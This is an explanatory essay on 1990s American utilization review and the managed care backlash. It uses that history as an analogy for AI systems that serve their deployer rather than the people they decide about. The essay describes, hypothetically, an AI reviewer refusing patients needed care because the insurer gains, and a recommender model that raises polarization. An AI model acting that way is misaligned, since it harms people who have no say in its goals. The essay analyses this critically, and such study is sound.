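# The 1990s backlash against managed care denials and what it suggests about AI that serves its deployer

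## Utilization review and the difference between serving the payer and serving the patient

In utilization review, reviewers working for whoever pays for medical care check case by case whether the care is needed and should be covered. American employers and insurers widely adopted it in the 1980s to hold down costs. In the 1990s patients and doctors turned against it and against managed care, the broader style of insurance that used it, and state legislatures, courts and Congress responded. Insurers still review care, and some now use algorithms. This history is relevant to artificial intelligence because the reviewers worked for payers but made decisions about patients. An AI system that does what its deployer wants, at the expense of the people it makes decisions about, is in the same position.

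### Who pays for American health care

Most Americans rely on an employer, an insurer or a government program to pay most of their medical bills. Employment-based insurance covered 53.8 percent of the population for some or all of 2024, according to the Census Bureau's *Health Insurance Coverage in the United States*. Medicare, the federal program mainly for people aged 65 and over, covered 19.1 percent, and Medicaid, the joint federal and state program for people with low incomes, covered 17.6 percent. These shares overlap because people can have more than one kind of coverage in a year. *Health Insurance Coverage* (Briones and Cohen, 2026) puts the uninsured at 8.8 percent, or 29.8 million people, for February through June 2026. Private insurers also have a large role in the public programs. In Medicare Advantage, for example, the government pays private plans to cover people entitled to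 Medicare.

As Fernandez explains in *Private Health Insurance*, employers and consumers pay insurers, and insurers pay doctors and hospitals as they provide care. The doctor who orders a treatment and the patient who receives it therefore spend mostly other people's money, which is the payer's basic reason for wanting a say in treatment.

In a fully insured health plan, an employer buys a policy for its workers, and the insurer takes the loss if their care costs more than expected. In a self-insured plan, the employer pays the claims itself and usually hires a company to administer them. That company is often an insurer, so workers may see no difference between the two, according to *The Regulation of Private Health Insurance*, a primer from the health policy research organization KFF.

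The legal difference is large because of the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA). ERISA overrides state laws that relate to private employers' health plans, though states may still regulate the insurance policies that some of those employers buy. It also gives patients in employer plans, whether insured or self-insured, court remedies that KFF describes as "exclusive, yet limited."

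A state law on utilization review therefore applies to insured plans but mostly not to self-insured ones. Fuchs (1997) estimated in *Managed Health Care*, a report for Congress, that roughly 40 percent of employees were in self-insured plans, but warned that surveys disagreed widely. The share is higher now. KFF's *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026), which includes state and local government employers, found 71 percent of covered workers in self-funded plans. The Center on Health Insurance Reforms' *ERISA 101* (2026), which counts only people in plans under ERISA, reports that about 78.4 million of 136 million are in self-insured plans.

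Managed care is health insurance that controls cost through review, limited networks of doctors, gatekeeping or payment incentives. Under older insurance, the patient chose a doctor and the insurer paid the bill. A managed care plan, as Fuchs describes it, arranges care through affiliated doctors and hospitals. It may check requests for treatment, negotiate discounts, or give doctors a financial stake in the cost of what they order. The only kind of managed care was once the health maintenance organization (HMO), which mainly covers care from its own network. Congress passed a law in 1973 to encourage HMOs, which many people thought would deliver care more cheaply. Looser forms followed, most notably the preferred provider organization (PPO), which pays part of the bill when a patient goes outside the network. In 2026, by KFF's count, 50 percent of covered workers were in PPOs, 12 percent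 were in HMOs, and fewer than 1 percent had a conventional plan of the older kind.

### What reviewers check, and when

Reviewers judge whether care is medically necessary, the contractual or legal standard it must meet to be covered. For decades this standard had little effect. In the 1940s and 1950s, insurers nearly always deferred to the doctor's judgment, according to a 2001 history from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. As costs rose, payers began to see some care as excessive, experimental or merely convenient.

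Much depends on who decides whether care is medically necessary. In the late 1990s, a team convened by Stanford University drafted model contract wording, which appears in the National Academies' *Stanford Model Contractual Language for Medical Necessity*. Under that wording, the treating physician recommends a treatment, and the plan's medical director, or a physician the director designates, decides whether it is necessary. A treatment can be medically indicated and still fall outside the definition. Some people also apply "medical necessity" to where a patient gets care and for how long, while others reserve it for the clinical need for a procedure and use "appropriateness" for the rest.

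The best early account of utilization review is the Institute of Medicine's *Controlling Costs and Changing Patient Care?* (1989), which attributes the spread of review to rising costs and doubts about doctors. Health care grew from 5.9 percent of the gross national product in 1965 to 11.1 percent in 1987, and research had persuaded many purchasers that much care was unnecessary and some of it harmful. In a 1983 survey, 14 percent of corporate plans required approval before a nonemergency hospital admission. A different survey in 1988 found such programs at 95 of 100 large firms.

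Utilization review takes different forms depending on its timing:

- **Prior authorization** comes before the care. Older sources call it precertification or preadmission review. In one of the committee's illustrative cases, Greta Harrison needs her gallbladder out and calls a toll-free number, and a reviewer then contacts her surgeon's office. The reviewer accepts the operation and the hospital stay but questions the plan to admit her two days early for tests. The surgeon agrees to admit her on the day.
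- **Concurrent review** takes place during a hospital or nursing-home stay, to decide how long the payer will go on paying. Michael Travers, recovering from a heart attack, has a reviewer who calls the hospital every third day until he is well enough to leave. His treatment never changes, but his doctor resents the red tape and he worries about the bill.
- **Retrospective review** comes after the care, when a reviewer goes through the claim or the medical record. The patient has had the treatment by then, and the dispute is over who pays for it.

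Reviewing care before treatment instead of after spares patients an unexpected bill, but those who are denied coverage and cannot afford to pay on their own may go without the care. Even after approving care, a plan can still refuse to pay if the information behind the approval was seriously wrong.

A denial is a decision not to pay for requested care. The outcome of Harrison's case is better called a reduction, a decision to pay for less than the doctor requested. The Institute of Medicine committee thought refusals of prior authorization were rare, though it complained repeatedly that it had little good evidence. Even a low refusal rate would not show that review changed little, since Harrison's surgeon gave up two hospital days without anyone refusing anything.

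Review can also work in the patient's favor. In the committee's third case, a girl with muscular dystrophy is in the hospital, dependent on a ventilator. The insurer's case manager arranges for her to live at home, with two shifts of nursing a day and a check of the house wiring. The employer agrees to pay for things its plan does not normally cover, because home care costs less than the hospital and the family will live better. In this case the payer and the patient happened to want the same thing. When their interests differ, the reviewer is, in the committee's phrase, "accountable to" the employer, insurer or other body that pays.

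People did most utilization review in the 1990s, as they had in the 1980s. Payers had made the rules for deciding cases systematic, but nurses and doctors applied those written criteria themselves, so calling the process "automated" could mislead.

### Direct and social alignment

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of AI alignment, and the distinction describes these reviewers well. A system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever the effect on others. It has social alignment when its goals take account of the welfare of everyone it affects. The operator, or deployer, is the organization that deploys the system and sets its goal. An affected person is someone the system makes decisions about but who has no say in that goal. The two kinds of alignment differ because of externalities, which are effects on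 people who neither agreed to them nor are compensated by the beneficiary.

Korinek and Balwit give the example of a recommendation model that its operator, Mark, builds to maximize user engagement on a social network. The model succeeds, but it also sharply increases political polarization. Mark finds out and does not change course. The model did what Mark wanted, so it is directly aligned, and the failure is one of social alignment. In another version, the polarization dismays Mark. The model and its effects are the same, but direct alignment has failed because Mark gave the system a goal too narrow to cover what he cared about.

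The two versions need different remedies. A dismayed Mark will fix the model once he understands it, and better engineering will help him, but an indifferent Mark needs a reason to change or someone with the power to overrule him. Similarly, if an insurer's reviewers refuse care that patients need and the insurer itself considers those refusals mistakes, it has a management problem and every motive to solve it. It has little reason to change if the refusals save it more than they cost, because the reviewers are then doing the job it wants done.

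All of this applies whether the reviewer is a nurse, a rulebook or a model. Korinek and Balwit define an agent as anything that is usefully described as pursuing a goal, including a company. They treat motivating an employee and programming a machine as closely related ways of getting one's own goals carried out. The payer hires the nurse, chooses the rulebook or buys the model, and in each case it sets the aim.

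Whether a nurse or software does the review still makes some practical difference. A nurse has professional norms and may feel sorry for a patient, and so may bend a rule or argue with a supervisor. Korinek and Balwit observe that social norms act on people and reach corporations only through the people inside them. An insurer that replaces the nurse with software removes one source of that influence, except to the extent that the software's developer has limited what a deployer can make it do. But Korinek and Balwit also point out that regulators can test a lending algorithm for bias more easily than they could test the separate judgments of many loan officers, and the same should be true of coverage decisions.

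Insurance differs from the recommender example because the patient belongs to a plan whose terms allow for review, and might be said to have agreed to review in return for a lower premium. In practice, that consent is weak. Most employers that offer coverage offer only one type of plan, according to KFF. A worker who accepts a contract covering "medically necessary" care also has not agreed to any particular interpretation of that phrase. The argument from consent is much stronger when the contract excludes a treatment by name.

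ERISA also requires anyone who exercises discretion over an employer plan to act in the members' best interest, as the Center on Health Insurance Reforms explains, so the plan's operator cannot legally consider only savings. But this duty constrains a payer only as far as members or regulators can enforce it, and members have limited remedies.

### Two thresholds for refusing care

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how far the payer's interest can differ from that of everyone affected. A treatment costs 5,000 dollars. If the patient needs it and the insurer refuses to pay, the refusal does 40,000 dollars of harm in worse health, lost work and later care. The insurer bears 10,000 dollars of that harm through appeals, lawsuits and lost customers, and the patient and others bear the remaining 30,000. If the patient does not need the treatment, refusing does no harm. A reviewer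 estimates the chance that the patient needs the treatment, then approves or refuses payment.

Refusing a treatment saves the insurer 5,000 dollars for certain, but it has an expected cost to the insurer of 10,000 dollars times the chance that the patient needs the treatment. The insurer therefore gains by refusing whenever that chance is below 0.5. If all the harm is counted, the expected cost is 40,000 dollars times that chance, and refusing produces a net gain only when the chance is below 0.125.

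| Chance the patient needs the treatment | Expected harm of refusing, to everyone | Part the insurer bears | Better for the insurer | Better counting all harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $2,000 | $500 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.30 | $12,000 | $3,000 | Refuse | Pay |
| 0.60 | $24,000 | $6,000 | Pay | Pay |

In the middle row, the insurer gains 2,000 dollars by refusing, and the patient and others lose 9,000 on average. Suppose the reviewing system is perfectly accurate, meaning that exactly thirty of every hundred patients it scores at 0.30 need the treatment. If it serves the insurer, it still refuses all hundred, along with everyone else scored between 0.125 and 0.5, without any malfunction.

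The general rule is that the insurer gains by refusing when

*p* < *C* / (*s* × *H*)

where *p* is the chance of need, *C* the cost of the treatment, *H* the harm of refusing it to someone who needs it, and *s* the share of that harm the insurer bears. Setting *s* to 1 gives the line that counts all harm. Better medical information can move patients out of the disputed middle, by showing that a particular patient almost certainly does or does not need the treatment, but it leaves both lines where they are. And if the insurer's share of the harm drops below an eighth, its line passes 1, and it gains by refusing even a patient who certainly needs the care.

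The line is still above zero when all harm is counted. At a 5 percent chance of need, the treatment is a poor use of 5,000 dollars no matter who pays, and this is the case for having review at all. A doctor who is paid for each service, and whose patient pays little of the bill, has reason to go ahead at almost any chance of benefit. Korinek and Balwit similarly argue that society should want operators to weigh externalities properly but need not want them eliminated.

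Remedies can lower the insurer's threshold by making the insurer bear a larger share of the harm. If lawsuits, fines and departing customers raised that share from a quarter to a half, the threshold would drop from 0.5 to 0.25. Taxes on harmful activity and rights that injured people can enforce in court, both of which Korinek and Balwit list as legal tools, would have this effect.

Other remedies take the decision away from the insurer. A legislature can require coverage of a particular service, or it can provide for external review, an appeal to an independent reviewer whose decision usually binds the insurer. External review also changes the insurer's incentives somewhat, since each appeal it loses costs it money. Rules that call for sounder criteria or better-qualified reviewers improve the estimate of need, but they leave the decision with the insurer and don't change its share of the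 harm, so it will still refuse at 0.30.

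## How reviewers decided, what they refused and what it saved, 1983 to 1995

Reviewers in the 1980s compared the doctor's plan with a written list, usually over the telephone, and did not calculate the patient's chance of needing the treatment. When the plan and the list differed, they tended to bargain before refusing. Payers adopted this method after years of mostly letting hospitals and doctors check themselves.

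### How review spread from Medicare to employers

When Congress created Medicare in 1965, it required each participating hospital to run a committee that checked whether care was necessary. Costs soon ran far above the forecasts, and the Institute of Medicine recounts that by 1970 critics in the Senate were calling this arrangement "more form than substance." In 1972 Congress set up professional standards review organizations, community bodies run by physicians. They had to review hospital stays in progress but could choose whether to review admissions in advance. Most delegated the work to the hospitals, and they had little power to penalize a doctor who ordered too much. Congress replaced them in 1982 with statewide peer review organizations. These had to decide beforehand whether to approve certain elective admissions, and their federal contracts committed them to cutting Medicare admissions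 by a set percentage.

Employers took longer to act. Businesses paid for about 17 percent of national spending on health services and supplies in 1965 and around 30 percent in 1987, and for much of that time they didn't question the bills. The oil shock of 1973, foreign competition and rising premiums led them to start. Deere & Company, the Illinois manufacturer, hired Medicare's review organizations in 1977 to check its own employees' hospital care. More employers were also insuring themselves. Among companies in one survey, the self-funded share rose from 19 percent in 1980 to 59 percent in 1986, and those companies saved their own money whenever an employee avoided a day in the hospital.

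Payers could insist on review because hospitals needed patients. Average occupancy in community hospitals fell from 76 percent in 1980 to 65 percent in 1987. Private review seems to have started where one purchaser dominated local medicine, such as a large manufacturer in a small city or a Blue Cross plan with a large market share.

The two surveys of employers covered different groups of firms, so prior review may have spread more slowly between 1983 and 1988 than they suggest. The estimated share of employees covered by such programs also rose steeply, from 5 percent in 1984 to perhaps half to three-quarters by the end of the decade. By 1995, most HMOs and over 90 percent of health insurance plans reviewed care, according to *Effect of Utilization Review in a Fee-for-Service Health Insurance Plan* (Rosenberg, Allen and colleagues, 1995).

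An industry grew up to do the reviewing, and the best count of it is *Utilization Review* (1992), a survey by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. The GAO sent questionnaires to 294 companies, and 79 of the 191 that replied reviewed medical and surgical cases. The number of these firms in business more than doubled between 1982 and 1989. About half belonged to another company, and 20 had a parent or sister company that was a health insurer.

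Eleven of the 79 firms had contracts that paid them extra if they saved their clients money, and those 11 covered about 10.6 million people. Two firms had incentive plans that rewarded individual staff for savings. GAO asked to see the incentive plans but received none. Most firms were not paid extra for savings, but all of them had to persuade purchasers that their service was worth buying.

### One request from telephone call to appeal

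Members and staff of the Institute of Medicine committee visited 12 review organizations in the summer of 1988. Together, their notes and GAO's survey show how a request moved through the review process.

A review began with a telephone call. The plan usually made the patient responsible for ensuring that someone called, and if no one did, the patient might have to pay a larger share of the bill. At one organization most calls came from hospital staff, while at another about half came from patients. The organization with the most advanced telephone system tried to connect each caller to a nurse within 30 seconds, and its calls averaged less than five minutes.

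If the patient or hospital had made the call, a nurse typically phoned the doctor's office to confirm the diagnosis, the planned treatment and the expected length of stay. The nurse often spoke to office staff instead of the doctor. At one organization, this happened in about 90 percent of medical and surgical admissions, though nurses nearly always spoke to the doctor about psychiatric ones.

The nurse then compared the plan with her organization's criteria. If the plan met the criteria, she approved the admission for a certain number of days and called back near the end of that time to check that the patient was leaving. If it did not, nurses at several organizations could negotiate, for example by suggesting outpatient surgery, admission on the morning of the operation or a shorter stay. Managers at one firm also acknowledged that a nurse who thought a patient should be admitted would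 sometimes "feed" the criteria to the doctor so that the request would pass.

Cases that the nurse could not approve went to a physician adviser. The industry's voluntary accreditation standards, published in 1990, required this step before a firm could recommend against care. Most advisers were practicing doctors who reviewed cases part-time. The firms in GAO's survey used an average of 85 physician consultants each, compared with four full-time physicians. Advisers at one organization spent about three hours a week on reviews, working from their own offices. An adviser usually telephoned the treating doctor and relied more on clinical judgment than on the written criteria. Another organization reported that its specialists were reluctant to call doctors in their own metropolitan area.

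The protection advisers gave patients varied by organization. At one third-party administrator, advisers turned down about 75 percent of the cases that nurses sent them. The nurses may have already settled or approved every case with merit, or the advisers may have mostly endorsed the nurses' doubts. The committee's notes do not show which. The administrator monitored how often each adviser upheld a nurse's recommendation to deny.

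The review firm formally made only a recommendation, and the insurer or employer decided whether to pay. GAO observed that insurers often accepted the recommendation. A firm could also certify an operation as medically necessary when the patient's plan excluded it. One organization tried to prevent confusion about this by including a warning in its letters.

A doctor or patient who disagreed could usually appeal, but the appeal went back to the review firm. Appeals took anywhere from hours to weeks. Most firms had a physician in the relevant specialty look at most or all appeals, but five said that none of theirs went to such a physician. Fifty firms reported formal appeals of prehospital denials, and at 16 of them the person who had issued the denial also did the first review of the appeal.

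Thirteen of those 16 firms gave details. At six, the original reviewer heard more than 80 percent of the appeals. At nine, reviewers who heard appeals of their own denials reversed themselves 40 percent of the time or less. Three firms said the original reviewer also made the final decision in over 80 percent of all their appealed denials. Such an appeal can correct a mistake caused by missing information, since the doctor can supply it. It is much less likely to correct a denial by a reviewer who understood the case but applied too strict a standard.

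### Criteria sets and what computers did with them

Review criteria are written conditions under which a hospital stay or procedure counts as justified. Some are specific to a diagnosis or procedure. In GAO's example, an appendectomy qualifies if the patient has acute or early appendicitis, or a gangrenous or perforated appendix. Others concern the level of care and apply to any illness. Under these, the patient must be sick enough, or need intensive enough services, to be in a hospital.

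The most widely used criteria in the survey came from a company called InterQual, and 34 firms reported using them. InterQual's main set was organized by level of care and combined the severity of the patient's illness with the intensity of the services required. It had separate screens for discharge. The Appropriateness Evaluation Protocol, which 17 firms used, also works without regard to diagnosis. A reviewer checks the case against a list of conditions and services, and one match is normally enough to justify the admission or day in the hospital. Milliman and Robertson, an actuarial firm, instead organized its guidelines by condition and gave target lengths of stay for patients without complications. Only three firms reported using them in 1990.

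Greta Harrison's gallbladder operation shows how a level-of-care rule can shorten a hospital stay without anyone questioning the treatment. If one item on the list is surgery under general anesthesia within the next 24 hours, she meets that condition on the day of her operation. Two days earlier she meets nothing on the list, because she is fairly well and waiting for blood tests, so the nurse has a reason to question the early admission.

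Reviewers judged length of stay by a different kind of standard. Fifty-six firms consulted tables from the Professional Activities Study, which recorded how long patients with a given diagnosis or operation had actually stayed, by age, sex and region. The tables did not show how long a patient ought to stay. Stays were shortest in the West, and one organization that the Institute of Medicine visited set its allowance at the western median minus a day. At least half of western patients had stayed longer than that. A patient could get more days, but the doctor now had to request and justify them.

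The payer's side thus had some control over how strict the criteria were. The organization that subtracted a day thought its purchased criteria were "too liberal" and planned to replace them with more restrictive ones of its own to cut admissions and stays further. Another organization complained that criteria from medical specialty societies allowed too broad a range of services, though it also worried that some criteria had a weak basis in clinical research.

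Experts told GAO that criteria should be developed by searching the medical literature, having a panel of physicians rate each indicator, writing several drafts and possibly testing for reliability, a process that took about a year. Fifty of 76 firms said they had developed their own criteria. Most involved physicians in some way, but GAO did not determine whether the firms had followed such a process.

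Even the commercial products had reliability problems. Researchers had two nurses apply three of the leading instruments to the same hospital records, then compared the nurses' conclusions with those of a panel of physicians. InterQual's criteria and the Appropriateness Evaluation Protocol were moderately reliable and moderately valid. The Standardized Medreview Instrument, which 14 firms in GAO's survey were using, did poorly on both counts. The researchers advised payers never to deny payment based on an instrument alone.

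Doctors often could not check the criteria themselves, because firms usually treated them as proprietary and restricted what they told physicians, hospitals and patients. The firms said that a doctor who knew the rules could "game" them by describing each patient in the words that would secure approval. The worry had some basis, since some nurses did feed doctors the right answers. But secrecy also kept doctors from pointing out bad rules, and the Institute of Medicine committee recommended opening the criteria to outside scrutiny.

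Review organizations used computers to varying degrees. Medical societies' review programs had pioneered computerized screening of bills after treatment. In prior review, one organization still gave its nurses a printed manual. Another had programmed all its criteria into its computer system, and its nurses could override them with a supervisor's permission. The most computerized of the first four organizations in the committee's notes aimed to use no paper from the first call to discharge. Its nurses entered up to 150 items of information about a case, and the system sent the case to a staff physician.

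At that last organization, nurses could not approve or deny anything. Every case went to a doctor, including the 25 to 30 percent in which the decision was virtually automatic, such as admissions for childbirth. The software stored, routed and counted cases, and in some places it displayed the rule. None of these organizations reported letting it refuse care.

The organization's policy determined how strictly reviewers had to follow the criteria, and more computing did not necessarily make them follow the criteria more strictly. The nurses with the printed manual had to apply its criteria in every case and refer any case that failed to meet them, while the nurses with the programmed criteria had some room for judgment.

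Bailit (1991), in *Utilization management as a cost-containment strategy*, predicted that clinical guidelines, computer-based decision support and electronic links between payers and doctors would reduce the need to review each case in advance.

### What reviewers cut and what they refused

GAO asked firms to report the outcome of their reviews in fiscal 1990 but did not verify the answers. Its averages per firm were as follows.

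| Outcome | Reviews with this outcome | Appealed | Reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before admission** | | | |
| Approved as requested | 13,103 | – | – |
| Approved for a shorter stay | 9,835 | 258 | 157 |
| Moved to outpatient care or another setting | 657 | 13 | 13 |
| Recommended for denial | 860 | 107 | 39 |
| **During the stay** | | | |
| Approved as requested | 20,822 | – | – |
| Approved for fewer extra days than requested | 6,826 | 128 | 59 |
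| Recommended for denial | 1,866 | 310 | 181 |

Each of these figures is an average over the firms that answered that question. For prehospital reviews, as many as 40 firms supplied one figure and only a handful supplied others. The 13 appeals and 13 reversals in the third row therefore do not show that every such appeal succeeded, and dividing 107 by 860 does not give the true share of denials that patients or doctors appealed. Firms conducted between 25 and 434,582 prehospital reviews a year, so a few large ones can dominate an average.

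Reviewers shortened stays far more often than they recommended denying them. Before admission, approvals for a shorter stay outnumbered recommended denials by more than eleven to one. During the stay, reductions outnumbered denials by almost four to one. About half the firms also reported the share of concurrent reviews that approved the doctor's request unchanged, which was 62 percent. The Institute of Medicine put outright denials at about 1 to 2 percent of cases, but on GAO's figures, reviewers gave doctors less than they had asked for in a large minority of cases.

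This fits what purchasers wanted at the time. Until the late 1980s, review focused on where, when and for how long patients received care, and much less on whether they needed it. Organizations told the committee that their biggest effects had come from moving cataract surgery, tonsillectomies, hernia repairs and similar operations out of the hospital and from eliminating hospital days before surgery. Losing a day before surgery usually mattered little to the patient, but losing a day at the end of a stay could matter more, as could a switch to outpatient surgery for someone with nobody at home to help.

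Reviewers had also begun to question whether treatments were needed. Of the 37 firms that listed the operations they most often recommended against for lack of medical need, 29 named hysterectomy, 15 named removal of the tonsils or adenoids, and 13 named nasal surgery. The committee expected this kind of review to grow, since payers had already collected most of the easy savings from changing the site and timing of care. It warned that the quality of the criteria would then matter more, because reviewers would be deciding whether a patient got a treatment at all.

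Appeals of recommended denials were uncommon at many firms but often succeeded. Results varied so widely that single firms are more informative than the averages. One firm reported that 289 of 525 appeals of prehospital denials succeeded, while another reported no successes in 500 appeals. The two firms probably differed less in accuracy than in practice, with one issuing provisional denials while it waited for more information and the other standing by its first answer. An overturn rate reflects the appeal process as well as the quality of the original decisions, and it leaves out everyone who did not appeal.

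### What review saved

Review companies advertised large savings. One showed the Institute of Medicine committee that hospital days per 1,000 members at a food and chemical company had fallen from 579 before the program to 389 two years into it. At a consumer products company, the rate had fallen from 1,065 to 703. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of North Carolina credited a pilot program with helping to cut hospital days by 37 percent, and Deere estimated that it had saved $11 for every dollar spent on review.

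All these figures come from comparing a group with itself at an earlier date, so they include the effects of other changes besides the review program. Hospital use was falling across the country in those years, partly because surgeons could do more operations safely without an overnight stay and partly because Medicare had changed how it paid hospitals. Deere's managers were also meeting with individual hospitals about overuse and had begun to offer HMOs.

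Estimates of the savings from review are lower when they use a comparison group. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Massachusetts began offering a review option in 1984. Its traditional plan had 680 hospital days per 1,000 members in 1983. By 1985 the rate was 600 for members without review and 520 for those with it, so about half of the apparent fall occurred without review. When RCA applied a set of new controls to roughly half its employees in 1985, its net benefit costs fell by 4 percent for that half and rose by 6 percent for the rest. The Massachusetts groups were not assigned at random, however, and purchasers who choose review may differ from those who do not.

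In the most careful of the early studies, Feldstein, Wickizer and colleagues compared one insurer's claims for 1984 to 1986 from employer groups with and without review, adjusting for differences in employees, case mix, local markets and benefits. They concluded that review had reduced hospital admissions by 13 percent, inpatient days by 11 percent and total medical spending by 6 percent. The reductions were concentrated in groups that had used the hospital heavily beforehand. Some of that concentration may have occurred even without review, because unusually high use tends to fall back toward the average.

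Their other finding, less welcome to purchasers, was that review lowered the level of spending once and had little effect on its growth afterward. Average premiums for conventional insurance rose by 11 percent between 1987 and 1988. At that rate, spending returns to its original level about seven months after a one-time cut of 6 percent. It remains below what it would have been without review, but an employer looking at its annual bill sees the old trend resume, as employers told the committee.

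Higher spending on other care also offset part of the saving. When review moved patients out of hospitals, spending on outpatient care rose, and payers had fewer controls on its use or price. In Philadelphia, Blue Cross wrote review into its contract with area hospitals in 1985. Over two years, inpatient days fell by 23 percent at the contracted hospitals and rose by 28 percent at other hospitals, most of which were specialized psychiatric or rehabilitation facilities. Bailit likewise attributed the limited effect on total costs to growth in services that nobody was managing.

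Insurers had reason to get these estimates right because they used them to set premiums. The Institute of Medicine committee's informal conversations suggested that actuaries had at first cut premiums by 5 to 10 percent for companies that adopted review, and later by only 1 to 5 percent. Nearly all the published estimates counted only the purchaser's costs. The Mayo Clinic expected to spend at least half a million dollars in 1988 meeting the requirements of hundreds of review programs, and no employer's calculation of its savings would include that expense.

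Unlike these studies, a 1989 trial in New York City assigned patients to review at random. Half the members of a fee-for-service health plan had their requests reviewed as usual. The other half received sham review, in which they followed the same steps but the program approved every request. Rosenberg and colleagues found that patients under real review underwent fewer diagnostic and surgical procedures. Real review had no other clear effect on how patients used care, and it did not reduce what the insurer paid.

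That result is hard to reconcile with savings of 10 percent or more if the savings came from how reviewers handled requests. But doctors whose patients were in the sham group still had to submit requests and had no reason to expect automatic approval. If the prospect of review had already led doctors to propose outpatient surgery or shorter stays, the resulting savings would have appeared equally in both groups, and comparing the groups could not detect them.

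### Why a low denial rate does not show a small effect

The sentinel effect is the change in what doctors request because they know someone will review it. One organization told the Institute of Medicine that it had seen this effect on both admissions and lengths of stay. For example, a surgeon who has twice had to justify a preoperative hospital day to a nurse may stop requesting one, even for patients with other insurers.

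Suppose, as an invented example, that doctors used to admit 100 patients a month from a certain group. Once review begins, they expect trouble getting 12 of those admissions approved and arrange something else without asking. They submit the other 88 requests, and the reviewer refuses one. The denial rate is about 1 percent, in line with what the committee heard, but admissions have fallen 13 percent, from 100 to 87. Feldstein, Wickizer and colleagues estimated an effect of that size.

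A denial rate of 1 percent does not show whether a review program was effective or pointless, because the rate counts only the requests that doctors chose to make. It could result whether review had deterred many other requests or had not changed what doctors requested. When the insurer UnitedHealth later gave up much of its prior review, it cited an approval rate of 99 percent, which fits either explanation.

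Persuasion makes refusals even harder to count. One firm believed that it had saved most of its hospital days by "persuasion, not denial." If a doctor agrees by telephone to operate on an outpatient basis, the firm may well record an approval. Persuasion may have achieved less than the firm believed, though. In the New York trial, only the patients under real review were exposed to it, and their hospital use was not clearly lower than the other patients'. If review did save hospital days in that program, deterrence is the more likely explanation.

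Deterrence also complicates the studies that used comparison groups. When most of a doctor's patients are subject to review, the doctor may adopt the same habits for all of them, reducing the use of care among unreviewed patients too. This effect, which some people in the industry compared to herd immunity, would make review look less effective than it was. No one had tested the idea systematically when the committee reported, although a similar decline had occurred among other payers' patients after one insurer's earlier program to encourage outpatient surgery.

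The sentinel effect is a problem for patients because it leaves them nothing to contest. A doctor tired of telephone calls may drop a request whether or not the patient needed the care. The patient then gets no denial letter and may never learn that the doctor had considered anything else.

### What was known about harm

The committee knew of very little evidence on whether review hurt patients. A qualitative study of preadmission review in Medicare found no sign of harm. Another followed Medicare patients after a peer review organization had declined to certify their hospitalization and found no appreciable harm. The committee found no research on how private review, which covered most insured workers, affected the quality of care. It also knew of no documented case of a private program endangering a patient, but it called the inference that review was therefore safe "obviously a tenuous"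 one.

There was reason to think that some review helped patients. Unnecessary surgery exposes people to anesthesia, infection and hospital errors for no benefit, so a reviewer who prevents it helps the patient as well as the payer. The committee could not document this effect either.

Harm from too little care is easy to miss unless someone follows patients for long enough. Researchers in one city tracked Medicare patients with broken hips before and after the government began paying hospitals a fixed sum for each case, which rewarded early discharge. Under the new system, patients left the hospital able to do less for themselves and were more likely to be in a nursing home a year later. The cause was a payment rule rather than a reviewer, but the main effect of private reviewers was also to shorten hospital stays, and nobody had done a comparable study of their patients.

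In an American Medical Association survey from the late 1980s, almost a third of the physicians who responded believed that delayed or denied authorization had made a patient's illness or injury worse. Only 30 percent of those surveyed replied, and the committee thought doctors with grievances were the most likely to have responded.

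## Why the public turned against managed care, 1993 to 1999

Reviewers refused few requests outright, and most insured Americans in the late 1990s liked their own health plan. Yet many believed managed care was making things worse for sick people and feared their own plan would fail them if they became seriously ill. News stories described such cases, and doctors, whom the public trusted more than insurers, said the fear was justified.

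More people also had reason to think about managed care, because HMOs' share of insured Americans rose from 24 percent in 1994 to 40 percent in 1998 (Marquis, Rogowski and Escarce, *The Managed Care Backlash*, 2005).

### What people told pollsters

The most detailed evidence comes from a telephone survey of 1,204 adults that Harvard University and the Kaiser Family Foundation (now KFF) conducted in August and September 1997. The foundation's *Is There a Managed Care "Backlash?"* (1997) reports the main results. Seventy-one percent of insured people gave their own plan an A or a B. However, 59 percent of the public thought managed care in general had made it harder "for people who are sick to see medical specialists," while 25 percent thought it had made this easier. Sixty-one percent thought managed care had reduced the time doctors spend with patients, but more people thought it had made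 preventive care easier to get than harder.

The foundation's questionnaire, *The Impact of Managed Care Legislation* (1997), worded one question in two ways. Interviewers asked half the sample whether managed care had increased or decreased the quality of care "for people who are sick," and 51 percent chose "decreased." Of the other half, who were asked about "patients," 45 percent chose "decreased." The six-point difference is small for groups of about 600, but other answers also suggest that people worried most about serious illness.

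The researchers sorted insured people under 65 by three features of their plans: a list of preferred doctors, a required primary care doctor, and required referrals. "Heavy" managed care had all three, "light" had one or two, and traditional insurance had none.

| Answer, in percent | Heavy | Light | Traditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades own plan A or B | 64 | 68 | 76 |
| Trusts the plan to do the right thing "just about always" | 30 | 31 | 55 |
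| Thinks the plan "very likely" to pay most of the cost of a serious illness | 44 | 54 | 69 |
| At least somewhat worried that the plan would put saving money first | 61 | 51 | 34 |

The last question asked people to imagine being sick and say whether their plan would then be "more concerned about saving money than about what is the best treatment." People in heavy managed care and people with traditional insurance differed by 12 points on grades but by 27 on this worry. The traditional group had only roughly 160 people, and only about half answered the question about serious illness.

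Traditional plans also used utilization review, which is not one of the three features. Tom Miller and Gregory Conko, writing in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation* (1998), cite a 1997 survey of mid-size and large employers in which all but 2 percent of conventional plans required prior authorization. Most people in the traditional group were therefore probably subject to review, yet they worried less. Many may not have known about it. Fifty-eight percent of all insured people believed that their plan would pay for almost everything their doctor thought necessary, and only 35 percent knew of guidelines that let it refuse. Yet 58 percent of the half of the sample who were asked said that requiring approval before expensive treatment would lower their opinion of a plan. Someone with these views could rate a plan highly for years and then feel cheated the first time it denied coverage.

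Opinion was mixed. More people thought managed care plans did a good job for consumers (34 percent) than a bad one (21 percent), and 28 percent had never heard the term "managed care."

### The cases that made the news

Two California jury awards made national news in the 1990s. In December 1993 a jury awarded about $89 million to the family of Nelene Fox, who had died of breast cancer after Health Net, her HMO, refused to pay for a bone marrow transplant. Health Net had called the transplant experimental, and most of the randomized trials presented in 1999 found that such transplants did not help women with breast cancer live longer than standard chemotherapy did. In January 1999 another jury awarded about $120 million against Aetna to the widow of David Goodrich, who had died of stomach cancer after long disputes over his treatment.

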